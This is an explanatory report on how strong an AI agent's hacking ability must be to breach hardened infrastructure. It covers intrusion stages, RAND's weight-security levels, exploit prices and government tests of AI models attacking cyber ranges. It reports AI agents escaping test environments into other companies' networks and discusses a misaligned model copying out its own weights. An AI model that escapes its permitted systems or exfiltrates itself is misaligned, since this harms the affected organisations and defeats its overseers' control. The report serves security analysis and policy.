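# How strong AI hacking ability must be to breach well-defended infrastructure

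## What "well defended" means and how an intrusion proceeds

In a computer intrusion, someone gains access to a computer system, or rights on it, that the owner did not grant. People used to plan and carry out serious intrusions, and specialists judged a network's safety by how skilled and well funded a team would have to be to get in. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to the country's companies that the worst attacks had long relied on "a small number of highly skilled criminals" and that this was changing (Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). The change comes from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools such as a command line or a web browser.

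Some AI agents have already entered networks that nobody told them to enter. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* describes multiple incidents in 2026 in which agents left test environments and broke into other companies' networks. In one incident, in July, OpenAI's models reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

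An escaping agent is an AI system that uses software tools to move beyond the systems and permissions its operators gave it. To do so, it has to get past the defences around the machines where it runs or those of an outside organisation. It may need to match or outdo the best human attackers, or it may only need to find a kind of mistake that nearly every organisation makes. A test in which an agent falls short of the best humans is reassuring if escape takes that much skill, but it has little relevance if a common mistake is enough.

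### Four kinds of weakness

Unless they trick staff, intruders get in through one of four kinds of weakness. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker exploits before the software's maker knows about it, so no patch exists and the defender can only limit what the intruder gains. A known vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw, which attackers can still exploit wherever the owner has not applied the patch. A misconfiguration is a setting or permission that leaves a way in even though the software has no flaw. An exposed credential is a password, key or token left where an outsider can find it, and using one looks much like an ordinary login.

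Finding a zero-day takes research on the software, and turning the flaw into an exploit that works outside the laboratory takes more work. Exploiting a known vulnerability used to take some skill too, so an unskilled attacker needed a better programmer to prepare the code. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research institute RAND, reports that AI has lowered this barrier. RAND gave people capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. With the chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours, both novices and technically trained people found the harder puzzles very difficult. RAND now finds that people with no security background can solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It infers that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon,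 if not now". This inference extends results from puzzles, which always have a solution, to live systems.

Weaknesses that an intruder can exploit without research are widespread. NSA and CISA (2023), the US signals-intelligence agency and its civilian cybersecurity counterpart, listed the ten misconfigurations that their teams found most often in large organisations. CISA's assessors alone had examined more than 1,000 network enclaves. The list includes poor patching and careless handling of passwords as well as default settings and excessive rights. The agencies found these weaknesses even in organisations with "mature cyber postures". The list is unranked and does not cover zero-days, so it does not show how often an intruder needs something more. CISA's Eric Goldstein, in *Joint Advisory on Top Cyber Misconfigurations Highlights Urgency for Software Manufacturers*, said only that some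 intrusions use novel methods and many exploit common misconfigurations.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides an intrusion into fifteen goals, starting with reconnaissance. Four stages, illustrated below with an invented company, are enough to follow the argument.

Ostrey Pumps employs 800 people. It has a public website, a gateway for staff to log in from home, an office network of laptops and file servers, and a separate engineering network that holds its designs. A directory server stores every account and its permissions. An intruder on the internet wants the designs.

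The first stage is initial access, which means getting into the network. If Ostrey has left the gateway unpatched for two months, or a contractor has accidentally published a working password, the intruder needs patience and a known method. If Ostrey has patched everything, exposed nothing and requires a second proof of identity at login, the intruder must find a zero-day in the gateway or deceive an employee, which takes a different skill from finding software flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four routes, which ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* lists as attacks on public-facing applications, phishing (deceptive messages), misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services. The figure is limited evidence for the importance of mistakes, because an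 attack on a public-facing application may use an old flaw or a new one.

Suppose the intruder now controls an accounting clerk's account. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than the account started with. If Ostrey is careless, the intruder can do this because the clerk is an administrator of her own laptop, or because a forgotten backup program runs with full rights and anyone can alter it. If Ostrey has been careful, the intruder needs a flaw in the operating system itself, which must be a new one if the patches are current.

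Lateral movement is using access to one machine to reach others in the same network. Oversights can make this easier, and NSA and CISA give the example of office printers and scanners, which often keep their factory passwords. Some also hold a powerful account so that staff can save scans to a shared drive, and an intruder who gets into one of these devices gets that account too. Where Ostrey has removed such accounts and walled off the engineering network, the intruder must find a separate way past each barrier.

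The intruder's last step is to carry out the goal of the attack. MITRE distinguishes exfiltration, which is stealing data, from impact, which is manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems. Copying the designs out is trivial if every machine is allowed to send any data to any address, but it takes a lot of work if the engineering network can reach only a short list of approved addresses and a large transfer raises an alarm.

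An intruder does not have to be brilliant at every stage, then, only at those where the defender has made no usable mistake. There are also usually several routes to the same place. As a first approximation, the skill a network demands is the difficulty of the hardest step on the easiest route:

required skill = min over routes of (max over steps on that route of the step's difficulty).

If an attacker needs a zero-day to get through Ostrey's gateway but nothing unusual to get in with the contractor's password, the company is only as hard to breach as the password route, and a better gateway would not make it harder. Much of the dispute about escaping agents is over whether a well-run organisation still has a route with no hard step.

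The formula measures a step's difficulty by how hard it is to carry out, but noticing that the step exists can be harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested several of them against a staging copy of its own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model chained five independent steps to reach other users' data, for under £150 in model use. The weakness was a misconfiguration in how the platform kept its users apart, but AISI's engineers called the path "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought a routine review was unlikely to find it.

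### Hardened and actively defended

"Well defended" has no agreed meaning. RAND's scales for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which anyone with a copy can run) grade a defence by the attacker it should stop, but people generally use the phrase without distinguishing between two properties that an organisation can have separately. The owners of a hardened system have patched, restricted and configured it to remove known ways in. An actively defended system has people or software that respond to an intrusion while it is happening.

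Hardening relies largely on two design principles. One is defence in depth, which means putting several barriers in an intruder's path so that the failure of one does not open everything. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of official definitions, includes one from NIST, the US standards institute, that refers to "variable barriers across multiple layers". The variety of the barriers matters as much as their number. Suppose Ostrey has three barriers and each stops nine intruders in ten. If they fail independently, one intruder in a thousand gets past all three. But if a single administrator's password opens all of them, anyone who obtains it at the first barrier can get past the other two, and the figure rises to one in ten.

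The other principle is least privilege, which gives each account only the rights it needs. The definition in NIST's *least privilege* limits access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" and applies to programs acting for a user as well as to the user, so it covers AI agents. Least privilege limits what an intruder can do with the clerk's account and so adds to the steps that remain, but it does nothing to keep the intruder out in the first place.

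Active defence also limits how long an intruder can operate and how much detectable activity they can generate. In a hardened network that nobody monitors, an intruder can fail repeatedly and keep trying. Two of MITRE's fifteen attacker goals, stealth and impairing defences, exist largely because someone may be watching.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) separates the two properties unusually well. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose design had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. It had separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated machine for administrators' work and protective software on its computers. It had no security team and no human or AI to respond to an incident, according to Help Net Security's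 *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The two OpenAI models named in the test's title took control of the research domain in every completed run.

Zero Energy was therefore hardened, with some gaps (its patches, for example, did not run up to September 2026), but it had almost no active defence. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, drew the same distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him cautioning that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and, separately, that they are no evidence a model could evade a capable security team. The builders also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6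 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The error shows that a security review does not catch everything, and it means the runs provide little evidence about initial access.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several practice networks, first with no opposition and then against AI defenders. Attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases without defenders and in 0–55% with them. The strongest attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the models that solved Zero Energy, so the gap is better evidence that active defence helps than of how much it helps now.

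Writers also differ over what they call hardened. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, yet the same model breached it every time. These findings can both be true if "hardened" covers different levels of defence.

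### What "strong hacking ability" can mean

Claims about whether an agent is a strong hacker are similarly ambiguous. They may refer to its peak skill on one hard problem, its reliability over a long chain of steps, or the number of attempts it can make.

When people talk about strong hacking ability, they usually mean peak skill. Elite skill, the ability of the best human teams, means finding new flaws in hardened systems and chaining them into a working attack. Superhuman skill would exceed that, and doing ordinary tasks faster does not count. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability also describes peak skill. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says a model can reach this level by developing working zero-day attacks across hardened systems without human help, or by devising novel attacks on hardened targets when given only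 a general objective. Peak skill varies between tasks. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% on isolated tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but at 52% on evasion, the ability that active defence tests.

Completing a long chain of steps reliably is a separate ability from completing a difficult individual step. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes a chain of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An agent with a 98% chance of completing each step would finish a 32-step chain about half the time, and at 95% it would finish about one time in five. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, shows a gap between these abilities in one model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On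 a simulated corporate attack of 32 steps, it finished 3 runs in 10 and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI reported in May that a later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs. Under the simple formula, that doubling corresponds to a rise from roughly 96% to 98% in the success rate per step, so a small gain in reliability can look like a large gain in ability. However, real steps differ in difficulty, agents can retry failed steps, and ten runs is a small sample. AISI also points out that the chain begins once the attacker has network access, which leaves out the first stage of a break-in from the internet.

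An intruder can also improve the odds by making more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. An attempt with a 1% chance, made against 300 different targets, succeeds somewhere about 95% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, because repeating one failed idea 300 times against the same patched gateway is little better than trying it once. Active defence also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and a 5% chance of alerting a team that shuts the intruder out permanently, the chance of ever getting in is at most one in six, however many attempts the intruder makes.

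### Three views

There are roughly three views on what an escaping agent would need. The first is that an organisation that takes security seriously has closed the ordinary routes, so only an agent with elite or superhuman skill will get through. The second is that even serious organisations leave known vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and exposed credentials in place, so an agent only needs to be competent enough to find and use them. The third is that persistence and scale matter more than peak skill, because a moderately able agent that can keep trying, in many copies and against many targets, will eventually find a defence that fails.

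## Security levels for model weights and the attackers they are meant to stop

The usual scale for matching attackers with defences comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It covers only the weights of the most advanced AI models. RAND chose weights because a thief who obtains them can run the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The scale has five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

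SL4 defences are meant to stop OC4 attackers. Whether an agent held behind those defences would need OC4 skill to escape with its own weights depends on what RAND counted when it defined the attackers and what it assumed about the defenders.

### The five attackers

RAND defines each class by the size of the whole operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical attackers |
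|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
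| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

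The gaps between classes are uneven. An OC3 operation with ten people working for four months uses a little over three years of labour, while an OC4 operation uses a hundred years. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Teams in the top two classes include specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations as well as hackers.

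OC3 includes both a criminal group with strong technical skills but no existing access and an employee, such as a senior researcher, who has much less expertise and money but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, so an attacker's class does not directly measure hacking ability.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

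RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Fifteen involve software flaws, stolen credentials or weaknesses in access control. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve intercepting signals or crossing into isolated networks, and three go through suppliers. Seven are physical, ranging from planting a device to a military takeover, and five rely on people, through methods such as bribery and extortion. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret.

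To estimate feasibility, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It asked how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed at each attack against a single target. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The experts commented on draft scores and debated them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The final scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, and they describe feasibility in 2024.

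RAND scores each attack vector against an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus any particular defence the vector involves beating. It counts an attack as successful if it helps the attacker advance towards the weights, even if several more steps remain.

An amateur (OC1) has at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, which is a score of 1. One capable professional with several weeks (OC2) scores 2, or 20–40%, and ten experienced people with several months (OC3) score 4, or 60–80%. OC4 and OC5 both score 5, so against an ordinary company this vector hardly separates a state's routine operation from its best one. The two levels do differ in direct access to zero-days at scale, which scores 2 at OC3, 4 at OC4 and 5 at OC5.

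A selection of the scores shows how differently the vectors respond to a stronger attacker.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability with a patch available | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expanding access, including privilege escalation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
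| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Scores in the misconfiguration row vary the least across attackers. An OC5 operation can spend a million times as much as an OC1 attacker, yet its score is only one point higher. RAND's estimate combines the chance that the target has the weakness with the chance that the attacker can and will exploit it. The scores probably vary so little because the experts thought the main limit was whether the weakness exists, since money does not help an attacker exploit a setting that the defender got right. Exposed credentials and unpatched software give even an amateur a 40–60% chance. But these estimates are for attacks on an SL1 company, so they do not show how often an amateur would find such mistakes at SL3 or SL4.

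### The five levels of defence

RAND used these scores to set the security levels. It assigned defences against each attack vector to the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that vector, then adjusted the lists with the experts. By that rule, defences against an individual zero-day start at SL2. However, an attacker who scores 1 may still succeed. A 15% chance of success scores 1, and across ten independent operations with that chance, the probability of at least one success is about 80%.

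SL1 should stop most amateurs. It consists of measures that any company can buy or switch on, such as multi-factor authentication, reasonably prompt updates and least-privilege access. RAND considers it reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

SL2 is good industry practice applied without gaps. A company at this level keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit, gives staff hardware security keys and has outsiders review its security. RAND does not include insiders among the attackers SL2 is meant to stop, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

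SL3 requires the developer to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access or a zero-day, and to have two independent layers of security. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code tests the defenses by trying to break in.

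SL4 relies on hardware at the most important points because RAND no longer trusts software there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected part of the processor while programs use it, shields the weights from the rest of the machine. SL4 also raises the number of independent layers of defense to four because the attacker may have many zero-days.

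SL5 puts weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network. Someone supervises every person who enters, and the developer makes its own software and hardware or buys only from extremely reliable suppliers. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but says only that a similar claim would be plausible for an SL5 system against OC5. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

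The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Matching SL4 to OC4 is therefore a compromise between experts who disagreed about what state attackers can do. RAND says that the lists are not a standard and should not override a security team's own judgement.

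### Work towards SL5 and beyond weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026, is a draft of detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The requirements are additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.

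The design's network has no connection to the outside world but can link several sites over encrypted lines. Systems that need direct access to the weights sit in smaller enclaves inside this network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. AI models' research experiments run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

The enclave boundary also has a physical limit on bandwidth, which should prevent theft of the weights even if other measures fail. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days of uninterrupted transfer, however good the attacker was at finding software flaws. To go faster, the attacker would have to defeat the limit or find another way out. The limit does not protect small secrets such as passwords.

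Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. Current AI chips also lack some of the protection their draft calls for. The draft counts a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider that might try to copy itself out. Defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such a model, but the draft contains no measures specific to it.

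RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes another design, for SL5 facilities that only run models already trained. The design strictly divides the system and uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction. This limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed, which would be hard to accept in a research network where people change code every day.

RAND has also extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the five attackers, lists 44 vectors and defines five levels for insights alongside the five for weights. It draws on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. Limits on bandwidth offer little protection because an important insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so the paper relies instead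 on restricting how much information any one person or system has.

Their experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, misconfigurations and deceiving staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these attacks succeed mainly because of human and process failures by the defender, and require little technical sophistication. This supports the idea that ordinary mistakes matter, but insights are spread across laptops, documents and people's heads, so a mistake that exposes an insight may not bring an attacker any closer to the weights.

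### Where AI companies stand

No AI company appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's levels, so available figures are mostly informed guesses. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with the companies, but acknowledged that the estimate was her own and that no one had stated it publicly.

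Two forum posts give similar estimates. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* puts OpenAI slightly above SL2, though this is a guess from the company's public statements, and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible. Elon Musk's xAI said it could prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which would mean roughly SL3, and the post calls this very implausible. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most companies at SL2 to SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

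*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay from 2026, gives the most recent estimate, which puts the leading companies at broadly SL3. Different people made the estimates, and none of them inspected the companies systematically, so the change from "SL2 to SL3" to "broadly SL3" doesn't measure progress. None of the estimates puts the industry as a whole at SL4, so none implies that a typical company could stop an ordinary operation by a leading state. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the highest-priority state operations, the threat at the top of the scale.

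### Thresholds for the attacking model

AI companies also assess their own models as potential attackers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers can use in practice.

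Critical is the higher threshold, and a model can meet it in two ways. The first is to produce zero-day attacks on hardened systems unaided. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) requires these to be "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that work against many critical systems in real use. The second is to devise new attacks on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general objective. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which it was still assessing.

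These thresholds measure what a model can do, while RAND's classes measure the resources an operation has, so one can't be converted simply into the other. A model that could produce zero-days for many hardened systems would match OC4 or better on two of RAND's 38 vectors, but it would not gain the access that a state has built up over decades. The thresholds are also too vague for the dispute about escaping agents, because neither "reasonably hardened" nor "hardened" corresponds to a security level.

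Company policies are supposed to tie the protection of a model's weights to the model's abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve such policies and lists weight security as a common element. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. In 2025 it recommended levels from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4, with SL4 for models that could do AI research with hardly any human involvement. Nevo objected that the framework asked only for SL2 even for models that substantially increased the ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo also criticised OpenAI for committing to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since described measures for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection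 of weights and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent, without giving a RAND level.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's comparison used version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. A policy of this kind is better evidence of the protection a company intends to have than of the protection around a particular model today.

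### From a security level to a required skill

A system's SL4 rating does not show that breaching it takes OC4 skill. Under RAND's definitions, most OC4 operations cannot breach an SL4 system, so an attacker who expects to succeed has to be stronger than OC4. A higher OC level would not specify the skill needed either, because RAND counts much besides skill as part of an attacker's strength.

The vectors that separate states from criminals show this. Nine of the 38 score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and more for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text counts eight). Six of the nine have little to do with finding flaws in software:

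- evading physical access controls
- penetrating the physical protection of hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- getting an agent hired by the company
- putting pressure on the organisation

Many of the measures that SL4 and SL5 add, such as more guards, device bans and integrity tests for staff, are meant to stop attacks that rely on physical access or insiders. An escaping AI agent acts through software, so it cannot carry out most of these attacks unless it can pay, deceive or threaten people into helping. Extra guards do not make it harder for the agent to attack through software.

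Many copies of a capable agent working in parallel could do OC4's hundred years of work in far less than a year, but they still would not have a state's legal cover or its ability to intercept communications. An agent can therefore exceed OC4 in labour and fall below OC1 in another respect, so no single class describes it. If it already runs on the developer's machines, it may resemble the OC3 insider more than any outside hacker.

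The mismatch can make the agent's task harder as well as easier. A state team that finds the software too well defended can bribe an engineer or plant a device. If that is the easiest way in, an attacker limited to software has to take a harder route, which may require better hacking than the state team needed. The security level alone does not show whether the agent's task is harder or easier than the state team's, because that depends on which routes are open to the agent and how hard each one is.

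A security level describes a system's design, but its protection also depends on how people run the system. Suppose a developer has built everything on the SL4 list, and an engineer investigating a fault copies the weights to an ordinary file store and forgets to delete them. An intruder can now take that copy without breaching the protected facility, and needs only enough skill to get into the file store, which may take no more than a working password. RAND warns that a thief can still steal the weights from an otherwise comprehensive system if less secure copies exist.

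*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor. If the report is right, the strength of Anthropic's main defences hardly mattered, because the group used the contractor's permissions. Using a model is much less than stealing its weights, so the case does not show that Anthropic's protection of weights failed.

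RAND designed the higher security levels to allow for mistakes. A hardware limit on outgoing data still works when an administrator sets a permission wrongly, and with four independent layers, a single error should not be enough to expose the weights. This is a good reason to trust SL4 and SL5 more than a long list of good practices, provided that the layers are independent and all copies of the weights stay behind them. It is less reassuring about companies' current security, because most of the estimates put them at SL2 or SL3, and RAND's design requires no independent layers at SL2 and only two at SL3.

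## The view that only elite skill breaches a hardened system

Suppose Ostrey Pumps has applied every patch, exposed no passwords, removed spare permissions and isolated its engineering network. An intruder can't use a published flaw, so they have to find a new one in the login gateway, which gets them only into the gateway itself. They then need a second new flaw to gain full rights there, and probably a third to cross into the engineering network. Few people can do this, and on the first of the three views an escaping agent would have to do it too.

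This view is reassuring only if current agents can't find new flaws and chain them together, which is a separate claim. If an agent acquired elite skill, breaching a hardened system would still require that skill, but the system would no longer keep that agent out.

### Who holds the view

TrustedSec, a firm that companies hire to test their defences, argues in *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* that a model cannot reason its way past a control that a system actually enforces: "A blocked process is still blocked." Noclip mode is a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls. If no network route exists between two machines, making the agent cleverer doesn't create one. Limits on login attempts still work when the attacker operates at machine speed. To get past a correctly configured control, the agent needs a flaw in the software that enforces it.

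Apple makes a similar claim about the iPhone. When it announced larger rewards for reporting flaws in 2025, it wrote that the only system-level iPhone attacks it had observed in real use came from mercenary spyware, which has historically been associated with states. Apple says these attacks cost millions of dollars to develop and are used against very few people. Apple has a commercial interest in the iPhone seeming secure, and it can't count attacks it never noticed. Still, the claim is plausible, because ordinary criminals would have good reason to attack iPhones this way if they could do it cheaply.

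The claim that AI fell short also had support in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people testing the new Anthropic and OpenAI models in real environments thought the models might still need considerable human expertise. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, argued similarly at the Black Hat Asia conference. According to a daily.dev summary, he accepted that models like Claude Mythos Preview could chain exploits by themselves, but he saw major gains only on shallow, low-severity flaws and thought people were still essential for checking findings and judging their impact.

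Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) had already rejected this claim in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, writing that agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". One reader objected that "sophistication" needed careful interpretation. The objection is fair, because an agent can run an elaborate operation without being able to find a new flaw in a hardened product.

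### What a chain of new flaws costs

Prices for unreported flaws give a rough idea of how scarce this skill is. Brokers buy these flaws from researchers and sell them to governments and other clients, and some publish what they will pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects these offers as of early 2026. The offers below come from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates.

| What the broker wants to buy | Offer |
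|---|---|
| Takeover of an iPhone without any action by its owner | $5–7 million |
| The same for an Android phone | $5 million |
| Full chain against the Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Escape from a virtual machine (VMware ESXi or Hyper-V) | $500,000 |
| Full rights on a Windows or Linux machine, starting from an ordinary account | $100,000 |
| Running code on a Cisco or Fortinet network device from outside | $100,000 |

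The highest prices are for exploit chains that cross several security boundaries, and those prices have risen. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a full chain in 2019 and later raised its maximum to $9 million, for a phone takeover delivered by text message. Apple also pays more the further an attack gets. It offers up to $300,000 to a researcher who runs code in the part of its browser that handles web pages and then escapes the sandbox, which limits what that code can touch. The maximum rises to $1 million if the attack goes on to gain broad control of the device.

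These figures are less reliable than they look. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks evidence about prices by reliability and classes brokers' public lists as offers, not sales. The $20 million that the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised is therefore only an offer. There is better evidence for the $900,000 that the firm Azimuth reportedly received for unlocking the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

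Prices also reflect the value of secrecy, not just skill. At the 2024 Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver, researchers attacked fully patched products, and the makers then learned of the flaws. The contest paid between $85,000 and $200,000 for full browser chains, according to TrendAI, whose programme runs it. Crowdfense's $1.5 million for Chrome is at least seven times as much for similar work. Much of the difference pays for secrecy, since a broker's client wants a flaw that nobody will patch.

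Exploit prices show how wide a range "elite skill" covers. An agent confined to a virtual machine on a fully patched Linux server might need one flaw to gain full rights inside the machine and another to escape from it. At Crowdfense's rates, the two would cost $600,000, which is within the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 attacker, a group of ten experienced people. An iPhone takeover, at $5–7 million, would need an OC4 budget. An agent that can find new flaws in one kind of system may therefore still be far from able to breach another.

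### An operation that needed more than hacking

For some targets, even several zero-days aren't enough. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The worm used four zero-days in Windows. Its makers also signed parts of it with certificates stolen from two hardware companies, which let those parts pass as legitimate software.

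The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm had to be carried in on something like a USB drive. Its makers also had to know how the plant had set up its industrial controllers and how to damage the centrifuges while the operators' screens looked normal. Engineers at the security firm Symantec analyzed the code and concluded that the attackers would have needed a replica of the control equipment for testing. They estimated that five to ten core developers worked on it for about six months, not counting support staff.

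Anyone with enough money can try to buy zero-days like those Stuxnet used. Detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to carry the worm across the air gap are much harder to get, especially for an agent that acts only through software. Stuxnet's makers needed both because they wanted to damage particular machines on an isolated network. An agent that only needs to run somewhere else can choose a target with an internet connection, so Stuxnet is not typical of what escape requires.

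### FrontierCyber: new flaws in real products

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test of whether AI models have the elite skill that a breach would require on this view. The models attack real products, including phones, routers, databases and online services. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. For each challenge, it specifies the target system, the objective (such as reading the messages on a phone) and the starting position, which includes the model's tools, any passwords it is given and a limit on time or computing. It also hides a piece of text that the model can obtain only by reaching the objective, so a model can't pass just by claiming success.

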